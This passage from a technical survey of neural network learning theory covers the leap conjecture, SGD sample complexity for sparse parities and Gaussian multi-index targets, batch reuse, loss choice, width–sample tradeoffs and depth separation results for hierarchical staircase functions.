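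The algorithm then trains the second layer for a number of steps that does not depend on d. Since all relevant weights have size Δ, neurons differ on the relevant coordinates mainly in their signs, and the second layer has to build the target from these sign patterns. For D = 2 this is easy to see with a squaring activation:

(z₁ + z₂)² − (z₁ − z₂)² = 4z₁z₂.

In general, the second layer multiplies each pattern by the product of its signs, and adding the results leaves only z₁⋯z_D and small errors. Abbe and colleagues proved that the final error is below ε for the targets z₁⋯z_D and He_D(z₁). Fitting other single terms would require neurons whose relevant weights differ in size as well as in sign.

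The second theorem covers sums of nested terms, in which each term multiplies the previous one by at least two new factors. An example is z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅. The first layer finds all the relevant coordinates in about d^(D−1) steps, where D is now the largest leap. With a suitable activation function, the second layer then fits sums of nested products such as this one. The paper outlines how to extend the argument to some sums that are not nested, but leaves the general conjecture to later work.

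Later results fill some of the gaps. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that, for uniformly distributed bits, SGD learns a product of k bits from about d^(k−1) samples if each update uses only the signs of the gradient. According to *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), most proofs in the area still assume that the layers are trained separately or at very different speeds. The survey cites one notable exception, Glasgow's proof that ordinary minibatch SGD on a standard two-layer network learns the product of two bits from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors. This is the k = 2 case of the conjecture.

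The general statement is still a conjecture. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) assumes it when comparing networks with regression trees, which learn merged staircases from about 2^P · log d samples. For saddle-to-saddle dynamics, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for two-layer networks on particular data, and calls the full course of training, especially in deeper networks, an open problem.

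### Plateau lengths at a constant step size

The second theorem gives the right total number of steps but makes the shorter plateaus too long. The step size has to be small enough for the largest leap D, so it is about d^(−D/2) throughout. A plateau with a smaller leap D_l still takes a training time of about d^((D_l−2)/2). The number of steps is therefore

d^((D_l−2)/2) · d^(D/2) = d^((D_l+D)/2 − 1).

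For example, with leaps of 2 and 6, the first plateau takes about d³ steps, although a leap of 2 on its own needs only about d steps.

A schedule of step sizes removes this waste if the leaps increase. Abbe and colleagues proved that if the step size is about d^(−D_l/2) during the l-th plateau, the plateau takes about d^(D_l−1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. At the end of each phase, the neurons with suitable signs have found exactly the coordinates in the terms reached so far. The later terms, which involve more unknown coordinates, have barely affected the weights.

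The order of the leaps affects whether the loss has separate plateaus, because neurons don't all find the coordinates at the same time. In z₁z₂z₃z₄ + z₁⋯z₆, the leaps are 4 and then 2. Neurons find the first four coordinates at random times spread over an interval of order d³ steps, and each then finds z₅ and z₆ much faster. By the time the slowest neurons have found the first four coordinates, others have found all six, so the loss has no second plateau. Abbe and colleagues expect separate plateaus in general only when the leaps increase, but they have not proved what happens when the leaps decrease.

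Their own experiment took fewer steps than the theorem predicts. At a constant step size, the formula for leaps of 4 and 5 gives d^3.5, or 10 million steps, for each of the two middle plateaus, but the run took about d³, or 1 million. They suspect that training both layers together somehow controls the noise without any change in the step size, but their proof technique cannot analyse joint training.

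### Learning times when the inputs have unequal variances

Exponents of d show how learning times scale, but not how many steps a particular network will take. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) proposes a small system of ordinary differential equations (ODEs) that predicts actual learning times for two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs. Each input coordinate xᵢ has its own variance γᵢ, and the target is a function of the rescaled coordinates zᵢ = xᵢ/√γᵢ.

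They replaced the network with a simpler model. It multiplies the input by a trainable matrix, forms all products of the resulting numbers, and adds up these products with trainable weights. For a target with few terms, training this model reduces to a handful of numbers. There is one number aᵢ for each relevant coordinate, which plays the part of the first-layer weights, and one number b for each term of the target, which plays the part of the second-layer weights. For the target z₁z₂ the loss is

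½(1 − C·b·a₁a₂)²,

where C is proportional to √(γ₁γ₂). At the start a₁ = a₂ = a₀ = 1/√d and b = 0.

Gradient descent on this loss keeps aᵢ² − b² constant, so aᵢ² = b² + a₀². On the plateau the bracket is close to 1, and b grows at the rate C(b² + a₀²). Integrating this gives a learning time of π/(2Ca₀), measured as the step size times the number of steps. For the target He₂(z₁), scaled to the same variance as the product, the relation is a₁² = 2b² + a₀² and the time is shorter by a factor of √2, so a network should learn the square of one input in about 71% of the time it needs for the product of two.

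For a product of k different coordinates with k ≥ 2, the time is proportional to a₀^(−(k−1))/C, which is d^((k−1)/2)/C. This is √d times longer than the d^((k−2)/2) in the earlier calculation, because here the second-layer weight starts at zero and has to grow too. Staircases work as before. In z₁ + z₁z₂, the rate for the second term contains a₁, so it rises after the network has learned z₁.

Turnbull and colleagues tested the predictions on networks with 100 inputs, a width of 8192 and a smooth activation function. The input variances fell off as (i + 6)^(−1.8). They trained for 100,000 steps of size 0.01, with 4000 fresh examples per step, or 400 million in total. Such large batches keep the noise small, so the experiment measures escape time, not the number of samples SGD needs. For linear targets, the predicted times agreed closely with the measured ones, and the factor of √2 appeared.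 For quadratic targets, the agreement was slightly worse when the inputs had high variance. They left out cubic and higher-degree targets because the predicted training times were too long.

The predictions also roughly matched the loss curves for z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, but these networks had only two or three inputs, all of them relevant, so they did not have to pick out the relevant coordinates from irrelevant ones. The plateaus came from very unequal variances, which were 0.02 and 0.00002 in the two-input case. Turnbull and colleagues saw clear steps only when the ratio of the variances was large, and they found no simple formula for the learning time of a staircase. Each result comes from a single random start.

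The equations do not follow rigorously from the network's training, and they cannot describe neurons that take on different roles. On He₂(z₁) + He₂(z₂), about 500 of the roughly 8000 neurons came to respond far more strongly than the rest, and the loss fell earlier than predicted. A second network, trained to check the cause, kept each neuron's mixture of inputs random and could change only a shared transformation of the inputs. No such group formed, and the loss followed the prediction.

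## Can gradient descent learn faster than the leap predicts?

The conjectured d^(Leap−1) step count is for online SGD, which uses each example once, with the square loss. Abbe and colleagues supported the conjecture with a lower bound for correlational statistical query (CSQ) algorithms, which receive only noisy correlations between the label and functions of the input. On some targets, a training method that violates one of the bound's assumptions needs far fewer samples.

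### The lower bound for correlational queries

For uniformly distributed bits, Abbe and colleagues proved that a CSQ algorithm that makes q queries, each with an error of up to τ, can learn a target of leap k whose relevant bits are in random positions only if q/τ² is at least on the order of d^k.

As in Abbe and Boix-Adserà's proof for noisy gradient descent, the algorithm is given the bits that are reachable in smaller leaps, and each query can detect only a small fraction of the possible positions of the remaining bits. For a product of four bits with d = 100 and τ = 0.01, there are 3,921,225 possible positions. Their squared correlations with a given query add up to at most 1, so at most 10,000 of them can exceed τ² = 0.0001. A single query therefore detects at most one position in 392, and for the rest the answer can be the same as if the target were zero.

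To apply this to a network, count the queries that gradient descent makes. One step on the first layer computes Nd correlations, and averaging over a batch of b examples gives each an error of about 1/√b. After T steps on fresh batches, q/τ² is about NdTb. Since n = Tb is the number of samples, the bound becomes

N · n ≳ d^(k−1).

For a network of fixed width, this gives the exponent of the 2023 conjecture.

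The count is only a heuristic for SGD, because the theorem allows the errors to be chosen to hide the target as well as possible, while SGD's errors come from random sampling. With a batch of one, the gradient contains the example itself, which a specially built network can decode. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) narrows the gap between the theorem and SGD with a lower bound for learning k-bit parities by mini-batch SGD that rounds each example's gradient entries to a fixed number of bits.

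For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues proved a lower bound of only d^(k/2), where k is the largest leap over all rotations. With these inputs, targets with different directions are no longer orthogonal, so one query can correlate with all of them. For example, the squared length of x has a squared correlation of 1/d with z² − 1 for every direction z. For products of two bits, a query's average squared correlation is at most 2/(d(d − 1)), which is about 50 times smaller at d = 100. Abbe and colleagues expected a better proof to raise the Gaussian bound to d^k. But Damian and colleagues later learned targets that depend on one direction of a Gaussian input from about d^(k/2) samples, by smoothing the loss (averaging it over random shifts of the weights). Processing each sample takes about d operations, so the total time is about d^(k/2+1), which is less than d^k for k > 2.

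### Progress on sparse parities under a flat loss

Sparse parities are the standard test case because they have no easier monomials to build on. Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained several kinds of networks on them in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). The error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped abruptly. The number of steps before the drop grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k.

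Barak and colleagues showed that SGD makes steady progress that doesn't show in the loss, rather than searching at random for the right bits, which could produce the same curve. Suppose a ReLU neuron has equal weights on d = 101 bits and the target is the product of four of them. The slope of the ReLU is 1 when most of the bits are +1 and 0 otherwise, so it depends on a majority vote. The average gradient on a relevant weight is the slope's Fourier coefficient on the other three relevant bits, which is about 0.0004 in size. On an irrelevant weight, it is the coefficient on that weight's bit and the four relevant bits, about 0.000012, so the relevant weights move 32 times as fast.

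The loss stays flat because the network's coefficient on the target depends on the product of all four relevant weights, which is tiny until all four have grown. The gradient is also hard to measure. Each entry has a random error of about 0.7 on a single example, so it takes about 3 million examples to bring the error of the average down to 0.0004. This is about 3d³, which matches the exponent k − 1.

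Barak and colleagues' theorem requires more data than this, about d^(k+1) samples. Kou, Chen, Gu and Kakade reduced the requirement to about d^(k−1) in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*. They chose the activation σ(t) = t^k, kept the second-layer weights fixed at ±1 and started the first-layer weights at ±1. The slope of this activation contains products of at most k − 1 bits. The average gradient is therefore exactly zero on irrelevant weights and, at the start, has size k! on relevant ones.

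Each step shrinks every weight by a fixed percentage. Unless the weight's gradient is smaller than 0.1 · k!, the step then moves the weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the gradient's sign. In neurons with suitable starting signs, the two effects cancel on the relevant weights, which stay at ±1. The irrelevant weights only shrink, and they become negligible after a number of steps proportional to k log d. The gradient from one example has a random error of about d^((k−1)/2), so a batch of about d^(k−1) examples is enough to keep the error below the threshold.

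This algorithm needs only 2^Θ(k) neurons, regardless of d. However, its activation function depends on k, so the designer has to know how many bits the parity contains.

### Using the same batch twice

Unlike online SGD, practical training usually reuses each example many times. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) proved that two steps on the same batch can be enough to avoid the slowdown from a large leap. Their theorem covers Gaussian inputs, a frozen second layer and a batch size proportional to d.

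Let h be a neuron's weighted sum on a training example with label y, scaled to have constant size. The first step adds a multiple of every training input to the neuron's weights, in proportion to its label. When the same example returns, the part of the weights that came from it shifts its weighted sum from h to about h + cy, where c is proportional to the step size. The other examples add only random noise. Apart from this noise, the second gradient therefore contains

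y · σ′(h + cy)

in place of y · σ′(h). This is a nonlinear function of the label, which a correlational query cannot compute. On a fresh example the shift would not occur, because the weights would contain no trace of that input.

When gradient descent reuses a batch, the network can learn a direction z if some function of the label, such as y² or y³, is correlated with z. For the target y = He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, neither y nor y² is correlated with z, but the average of y³z is 324. Dandi and colleagues tested this target with d = 5000 and a single ReLU neuron. Gradient descent on one batch of 15,000 examples found the direction in two steps. With a fresh batch at each step, it learned nothing in the same time. The theory for online SGD predicts that learning this target takes about d² = 25 million samples.

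The proof relies on Gaussian inputs, but Dandi and colleagues argue that the mechanism does not. For bits, consider

y = z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Its leap is 3, so online SGD should need about d² samples. Squaring the label gives

y² = 4 + 2(z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₂z₃ + z₂z₄ + z₃z₄),

which reveals three of the bits at once. After that, z₁ is the only unknown bit in every monomial of y, and a learner that can use y² faces a target of leap 1.

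The shift cy is proportional to the step size, so very small steps remove the benefit. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the number of samples needed changes abruptly as the step size grows. For a single direction with information exponent k, small steps need about d^(k−1) samples. With larger steps, the number depends instead on the generative exponent, which is the lowest information exponent among all functions of the label. If the generative exponent is 1 (as for He₃) or 2, about d samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

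No function of the label helps when the target has certain symmetries. If y = He₄(z), reversing the sign of z leaves y unchanged, so no function of y is correlated with z. Neither version of gradient descent found this direction in Dandi and colleagues' simulations. The Gaussian target z₁z₂z₃ has a similar symmetry, since reversing the signs of any two coordinates leaves it unchanged. Transforming the label doesn't help with sparse parities of bits either, because every function of a ±1 label has the form u + vy.

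### Changing the loss function

Changing the loss can make the gradient depend nonlinearly on the label, even without reusing examples. The gradient of a loss ℓ(F, y) depends on the label y only through the derivative of ℓ with respect to the network's output F. For the square loss this derivative is F − y, which is linear in y, so correlational queries are enough to estimate the gradient. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* points out that other losses may require general statistical queries.

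The slope of the absolute loss |F − y| with respect to F is the sign of F − y. Suppose the target is the four-monomial one from the previous section and the network initially outputs 1 on every input. The slope of the square loss is then proportional to 1 − y, which is not correlated with any single bit. The slope of the absolute loss is the sign of 1 − y, which has correlation ⅛ with z₁ and −⅛ with each of z₂, z₃ and z₄. The average gradient of the absolute loss therefore separates all four relevant bits from the others at the first step.

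Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024) turned this observation into a theorem in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*. They defined a type of query that returns the gradient of a chosen loss for any model, and worked out how many such queries are needed to find the support of a sparse function. The number is the same as for CSQ algorithms when the loss is the square loss, and the same as for general SQ algorithms when it is the absolute loss or one of some other simple losses. Their result also describes which targets a two-layer network can learn from O(d) samples in the mean-field regime.

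Label transformations are less powerful when the number of relevant directions grows with d. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) studies sums of about d^γ functions, each depending on a different direction of a Gaussian input. When the number of directions is fixed, an SQ algorithm that transforms the labels learns polynomials from about d samples. For any fixed γ > 0, however, a suitable choice of functions can make the exponent of d in the SQ lower bound arbitrarily large.

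### Training to convergence on a fixed data set

In 2023, Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that training with many passes over a fixed data set needs at least about d^max(Leap/2, 1) samples. For He₃ with d = 5000, this is about 350,000, ignoring constants, while Dandi and colleagues used 15,000. Dandi and colleagues' theorem disproves the conjecture for Gaussian inputs by showing that about d samples are enough for a broad class of targets with any leap.

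The exponent Leap/2 still appears when no transformation of the label helps. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, studied targets that depend on only a few directions of the input, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. One example is a noisy parity, the sign of z₁z₂⋯z_k plus random noise, which an algorithm that computes eigenvectors of a large matrix learns from about d^(k/2) samples. They also proved a matching lower bound for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which researchers use as a stand-in for all polynomial-time algorithms. Their algorithm does not train a network, so it remains open whether gradient descent on a fixed data set achieves the same rate.

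Two passes do not help with targets that are even functions, such as z². One-pass SGD needs about d log d samples for any even target with information exponent 2. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) shows that gradient descent on the whole data set needs fewer samples, but the number of passes must grow with d. This can save at most a factor of log d, because no method can find an unknown direction from far fewer than d samples. According to the paper, one-pass SGD with a modified loss already achieves the gain from two passes.

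*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) finds that networks can learn most other targets that depend on a fixed number of directions in Gaussian data, using close to the minimum number of samples, about d. The main question is now the constant in front of d rather than the exponent. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study the ratio of samples to dimension, n/d, at which a two-layer network starts to find the relevant directions.

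Sharp thresholds in the amount of data also occur for sparse parities. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained ReLU networks of width 512 on fixed data sets, adding random noise to each full-batch gradient step. The network's coefficient on the parity was zero up to a critical number of examples, then rose abruptly. They attribute the sharp improvement above the threshold to competition between neurons. Neurons that start slightly better aligned with the parity receive larger updates. As they reduce the error, the gradient on all other neurons shrinks, and weight decay keeps those neurons close to their starting distribution.

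### Width in exchange for samples

The inequality N · n ≳ d^(k−1) suggests that a wider network could learn a sparse parity from fewer samples. Extra neurons help only if they differ enough to provide new information. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, using networks whose neurons each start with only s non-zero weights.

If those s weights include all k relevant bits, the neuron's problem has s inputs instead of d, and the relevant part of its gradient is much larger. With d = 100, k = 3 and s = 10, only about one neuron in 1,350 has all three relevant bits, so the network must be wide enough to contain some by chance. In their theorem, the number of samples is proportional to (s/k)^(k−1) · d², up to a logarithmic factor. For k = 3, reducing s from 100 to 10 therefore cuts the number of samples by a factor of 100. In their experiments,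 wider networks with sparse initial weights needed less data, both on parities and on some real tabular data.

Suzuki and colleagues (2023) proved that a noisy form of gradient descent learns any k-bit parity from about d samples, but with width and step count exponential in d. The table compares these results, leaving out the dependence on the error and all logarithmic factors except in the step count for sign SGD, which is itself logarithmic.

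| Method | Width | Samples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues, mini-batch SGD | 2^Θ(k) | d^(k+1) | d |
| Kou and colleagues, sign SGD | 2^Θ(k) | d^(k−1) | log d |
| Edelman and colleagues, s non-zero weights per neuron | (d/s)^k | (s/k)^(k−1) · d² | constant |
| Suzuki and colleagues, noisy gradient descent | e^d | d | e^d |

Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, replaced the number of neurons with an "effective width" R. This is the number of basis functions needed to approximate the outputs of all the neurons to a given accuracy, so a thousand identical neurons have an effective width of 1. In their model, the learner receives gradients with errors of up to τ and cannot change its first layer if every gradient entry it receives is zero. For parities and non-negative weights, the smallest effective width that allows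 learning is about d^(k−1)τ², up to logarithmic factors. If τ² shrinks like 1/n as the learner collects more samples, the condition becomes

n · R ≈ d^(k−1).

The matching construction gives each neuron equal weights on a pool of s bits. If the pool contains all but one of the relevant bits, the gradient on the remaining bit is about s^(−(k−1)/2), which is larger for small pools. But covering every combination of k−1 bits takes about (d/s)^(k−1) pools. With d = 100 and k = 3, a pool of all 100 bits gives a gradient of about 0.01 and requires about 10,000 samples. Pools of 10 bits give a gradient of about 0.1 and require about 100 samples, but the network needs about 100 such pools, times a logarithmic factor.

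The relation between samples and precision is exact only while the first layer stays fixed, and Singh and colleagues use it as an approximation for real training. For weights of mixed sign, they proved a weaker bound, with d^(k−2) instead of d^(k−1).

Singh and colleagues also trained networks on three-bit parities with d = 5, 7, 9 and 11, and estimated the effective width at every step. The sum of these estimates over the whole run grew roughly like d², as the relation predicts, though with inputs this short it is hard to distinguish d² from nearby powers. At d = 10, networks with a larger effective width fitted the training data in fewer steps, but beyond a certain width they took longer to do well on new data. Singh and colleagues suggest that the second layer fits the training examples so quickly that little error remains to drive feature learning in the first layer.

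### Samples in exchange for time

The leap combines sample count and running time into one measure, but the two can scale differently. Online SGD learns a k-bit parity from about d^(k−1) samples in time d^k. The matrix algorithm of Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz takes about the same time, apart from a factor of √d when k is odd, but uses only d^(k/2) samples. They therefore define two versions of the leap, one for samples and one for time. Each measures the hardest stage of finding the relevant directions a few at a time.

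On some targets, the two versions favour different sequences. One such target has ten unknown directions, with d = 100. The label is a noisy parity of the first four directions in one example out of 1,000 and of the last eight in all the others, so the two parities share two directions. The larger parity is harder to learn but appears in nearly every example.

| Parity learned first | Samples | Time |
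|---|---|---|
| Eight directions | d⁴ = 10⁸ | d⁸ = 10¹⁶ |
| Four directions | d⁵ = 10¹⁰ | d⁷ = 10¹⁴ |

Starting with the rare parity takes 100 times as many samples but, apart from a logarithmic factor, only a hundredth of the computation. The lower bounds of Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz indicate that no algorithm can achieve both the smaller sample count and the shorter running time.

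## What does depth add?

The leap conjecture gives the same number of steps for a two-layer network as for a deeper one, provided that both can fit the target. This is plausible only because the number P of relevant bits stays fixed while d grows.

### Finding the bits and fitting the function

Once training has found the P relevant bits, the network only has to fit a function with 2^P possible inputs. A deeper network might do this with fewer neurons or steps, but for fixed P it would save only a constant factor, and the theory leaves out constant factors.

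When P grows with d, the number 2^P is no longer constant. With P = 40, for instance, it is about 10¹². Abbe and colleagues discussed this case in 2023 with an example in which finding the bits is easy and fitting the function may not be:

h(z) = z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₃ + … + Pz_P + (the product of all zᵢ with i in G).

The learner knows the set G of positions, but not which input bits occupy which positions. The target has leap 1, so SGD finds the P relevant bits from the linear part, but it still has to learn the product. If P = 40 and G contains 20 positions, there are about 138 billion products of 20 of the 40 bits, and only one correlates with the part of the target that the network has not yet learned.

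An SQ algorithm needs no further queries at this point. A bit with coefficient 7 must be z₇, so the algorithm only has to check whether 7 is in G. Gradient descent on a regular network has no obvious way to use the coefficients like this. Abbe and colleagues expected that how hard the product is to learn would depend on the architecture and training settings, and that the leap would remain relevant for growing P in less contrived cases.

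The shortcut exists only because the coefficients differ. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), Ren, Wang and Lee consider the sum of all d bits plus the product of an unknown half of them. This target also has leap 1, but its linear part gives no information about which bits are in the product. Learning the product is therefore as hard as learning a dense parity alone, which no efficient SQ algorithm can do.

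### Hierarchical staircase functions

Ren, Wang and Lee therefore defined a class of targets whose large monomials come with smaller ones that a network can multiply together. The definition builds up a collection of monomials in rounds:

1. The collection starts with the constant 1 and all d single bits. It includes bits that have no term of their own in the target, because the network receives them as inputs anyway.
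2. Each later round multiplies up to D members of the collection in every possible way, and adds those products that are monomials of the target.

A target is a hierarchical staircase function of depth L and local degree D if the collection contains all the target's monomials after L − 1 of these later rounds. A product can be shorter than one of its factors because shared bits cancel. For example, x₁x₂x₃ times x₃ is x₁x₂.

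The leap is the number of new bits a monomial adds, while the local degree is the number of factors the network has to multiply at once. These numbers can differ greatly. The table gives the smallest possible local degree for each target.

| Target | Leap | Local degree | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁⋯z_P | 1 | 2 | P |
| z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| z₁ + … + z_P + z₁⋯z_P | 1 | P | 2 |
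| z₁⋯z_P | P | P | 2 |

With local degree 2, the degree of the monomials can double in every round, so a target of depth 11 can contain a product of 1,024 bits. A staircase that adds one bit at a time needs depth 1,024 to reach that degree.

The class also contains some decision trees, which test one bit at a time and choose the next bit to test according to the result. The condition is that no bit appears twice in the tree. "If x₁ then x₂ else x₃" is the simplest case. Suppose the tree first tests x₁ and then continues with one of two subtrees, which compute f₋ and f₊. The whole tree computes

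(1 − x₁)/2 · f₋ + (1 + x₁)/2 · f₊.

Every non-constant monomial of a subtree appears twice in this target, once alone and once multiplied by x₁. A network that has learned the monomial alone can get the other term by multiplying by x₁. A tree that makes at most ten tests on any input can involve 1,023 different bits, yet it is a hierarchical staircase function of depth 10 and local degree 2.

### A target built by repeated pairing

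To separate deep networks from shallow ones, Ren, Wang and Lee used a subclass called deep quadratic functions. The number of bits d is a power of 2. The target pairs up the bits and multiplies each pair, then pairs up the products and multiplies again, until a single product of all d bits remains. It contains every product that occurs along the way. For d = 8, one such function is

f(x) = (1/√3) · [½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂⋯x₈].

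The factors give each level the same weight. Inside the bracket, the squared coefficients sum to 4 · ¼ = 1 for the four pairs, 2 · ½ = 1 for the two products of four bits, and 1 for the last product. Dividing the total of 3 by 3 gives an average squared value of 1. The coefficients are about 0.289, 0.408 and 0.577.

The learner is not given the pairing. There are 105 ways to pair eight bits and three ways to pair the resulting products, which makes 315 possible targets.

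The leap of this function is 2, because each of the four pairs adds two new bits and the three longer products add none. The leap is also 2 for d = 1,024, where the target has 1,023 monomials and the largest contains every bit. That largest monomial alone would have leap 1,024.

The function is hard to approximate with a low-degree polynomial because long monomials carry much of its average squared value. For d = 1,024, the function has ten levels, and the monomials in six of them have at least √d = 32 bits. These six levels carry 60% of the average squared value. For every d, at least one third of the monomials have at least √d bits.

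### Why constant depth is not enough

Ren, Wang and Lee proved that networks of constant depth cannot approximate these functions well, under three conditions:

- The number of hidden layers is fixed, and their width is at most polynomial in d.
- No weight matrix stretches any vector by more than a factor C_W, and the vector of output weights has length at most 1. C_W may grow with d, but extremely slowly. With two hidden layers, it must stay below d^(1/4096).
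- The activation functions are smooth. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not, because of its kink at zero.

Standard random initial weights satisfy the bound on hidden-layer weight matrices with high probability when neighbouring layers have similar widths. The theorem then gives an L² error (the square root of the average squared error) of at least ¼ for all sufficiently large d. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The lower bound of ¼ holds for every choice of weights within the limits, however they were trained.

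The proof shows that such a network is close to a polynomial whose degree is a power of log d, which is much less than √d for large d. Such a polynomial has no monomials with √d or more bits, so by Parseval's theorem its average squared error is at least ⅓, an L² error of about 0.58. The network's error can be only slightly smaller.

Ren, Wang and Lee found the polynomial by replacing each activation function with a polynomial that agrees with it closely on an interval. A neuron's weighted sum is rarely far from its average, so a fairly short interval around the average covers nearly all inputs. The degree of the whole network's polynomial is the product of the degrees in each layer.

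A few inputs cause difficulty because a weighted sum falls outside its interval, where the polynomial grows quickly and the polynomials in later layers amplify the error. If every layer had an interval of the same length R, the chance of leaving it would shrink like e^(−R²), but with two or more layers the possible error would grow faster than this chance shrinks. The proof instead chooses the intervals backwards from the last layer, making each earlier interval long enough that a first departure there is very unlikely compared with the error that later layers could produce. As a result, the power of log d in the total degree roughly doubles with every layer. This is acceptable for a fixed number of layers, but the argument fails when the number of layers grows like log d.

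"Sufficiently large d" can be very large. For one hidden layer, the proof bounds the degree by (log d)¹², ignoring constants, which drops below √d only once d reaches about 10⁴⁹. For two hidden layers, the bound is (log d)⁶⁰, and d has to reach about 10³⁴⁸. The polynomial approximation may well be much better than the proof guarantees, but the theorem gives no information about inputs of realistic size.

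The limit on the weights is also essential. A single neuron with a cosine activation can compute the product of any set S of bits:

cos(π|S|/2 − (π/2) · Σ xᵢ) = ∏ xᵢ, with i running over S.

For two bits that are both +1, the cosine is cos(0) = 1, and if one is −1, it is cos(π) = −1. A two-layer network with d − 1 such neurons therefore represents a deep quadratic function exactly. But the neuron for the product of all d bits has a weight vector of length (π/2)√d, or about 50 for d = 1,024, and this length exceeds the theorem's limit when d is large. The lower bound rules out shallow networks with small weights but leaves open whether gradient descent could make a shallow network's weights grow large enough to represent the function.

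### How a deep network finds the products

Ren, Wang and Lee proved the other half of the separation by showing that a network with log₂d + 1 layers learns every deep quadratic function in polynomial time. They train the layers in order, as in the 2021 construction with squaring neurons.

Each layer receives the d input bits and up to s outputs of the previous layer, where s is the number of monomials in the target. It computes every product of up to D of these signals. For d = 8 there are at most 15 signals, which give 121 products, counting the constant and the signals themselves. The layer's prediction is a weighted sum of its products, with one trainable weight for each. Training fits this sum to the whole target on a fresh set of examples, as if there were no later layers.

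All weights start at zero. Training uses coordinate descent, going through the products once in a fixed order. It runs gradient descent on the current product's weight alone, then sets that weight to exactly zero if it ends up below a threshold. The next layer receives only the products with nonzero weights.

On the target with eight bits, the layers work as follows:

- In the first layer, the weight of x₁x₂ rises to its coefficient, 0.289, and the same happens for the other three true pairs. The target has no x₁x₃ term, so that weight stays close to zero, and the threshold of 0.036 removes whatever noise it has picked up.
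- The second layer receives 0.289x₁x₂ and 0.289x₃x₄. Their product is 0.083x₁x₂x₃x₄, which needs a weight of about 4.9 to reach the coefficient 0.408.
- The third layer multiplies the two products of four bits and gets 0.167x₁x₂⋯x₈. A weight of about 3.5 gives the coefficient 0.577.

The theorem's network has a fourth layer, which for this target only fits the same seven terms again.

Training the weights in sequence also removes duplicates. In the second layer, x₁x₂ is available both as the product of two input bits and as an output of the first layer. Whichever copy is trained first fits the full coefficient, so the other's weight stays near zero and the threshold deletes it. Training all the weights at once would divide the coefficient between the two copies. The next layer would then multiply copies by copies, soon producing more than the s places can hold.

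Selection and the removal of duplicates keep the search small. With d = 1,024, each layer tests about 2.1 million products, while there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible monomials. The theorem covers all hierarchical staircase functions with constant local degree and an average squared value of at most 1. The network size, number of samples and running time are polynomial in d, L, s and 1/κ, where κ is the size of the smallest coefficient.

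For deep quadratic functions, the polynomial sample bound is about d¹⁰ per layer. A factor of d⁴ comes from the square of the number of products, which grows like d², and the remaining d⁶, up to logarithmic factors, comes from 1/κ¹². Measuring a single coefficient of size κ directly takes only about 1/κ² samples, or roughly d, so the exponent 10 probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the task.

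Unlike a standard network, the learner also has built-in multiplication and a built-in rule for dropping outputs, and its designer must choose D, s and the threshold. Ren, Wang and Lee partly addressed this by showing how to convert the trained network into an ordinary fully connected one with cosine activations and log₂d + 3 layers. Each neuron multiplies only two signals, so no weight matrix stretches a vector by more than a factor of about 5. The converted network meets every condition of the lower bound except constant depth, so the comparison between deep and shallow networks is fair. But the conversion happens after training, and Ren, Wang and Lee left open whether gradient descent could train all layers of such a network together.

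### Many relevant directions in Gaussian data

An earlier result on depth concerns Gaussian inputs and networks with three layers. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, studied targets that depend on d^ε unknown directions, with ε between 0 and 1. Let zᵢ be the input's component along the i-th direction. The target is f(x) = g(h), where

h = d^(−ε/2) · Σ aᵢ p(zᵢ),

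p is a polynomial of degree k, the aᵢ are fixed weights, and g is a function of one variable. The number of relevant directions grows with d, but all of them act through the single number h.

If d = 10,000 and ε = ½, there are 100 directions. Each consists of 10,000 numbers, so there are a million unknowns, and the first layer needs about d^(1+ε) = 10⁶ examples to find them. The problem then has 100 dimensions instead of 10,000. If p has degree 3, the second layer needs about 100³ = 10⁶ examples to learn h, or about d^(kε) for degree k. The last layer only has to fit a function of one number.

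The table shows which parts of a target of this size each method can fit, with g = tanh and p = He₂ + He₃.

| Examples | Kernel method | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| d^1.5 = 10⁶ | nothing | parts of degree 2 and 3 | the whole target |
| d² = 10⁸ | part of degree 2 | parts of degree 2 and 3 | the whole target |
| d³ = 10¹² | parts of degree 2 and 3 | also the part of degree 6 | the whole target |

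A two-layer network also finds the 100 directions, but its second layer must then fit f directly as a polynomial in 100 variables. Because it never forms h, it needs many more examples to fit the higher-degree terms that tanh produces. The figures for two layers come from this kind of heuristic argument, not from a lower bound.

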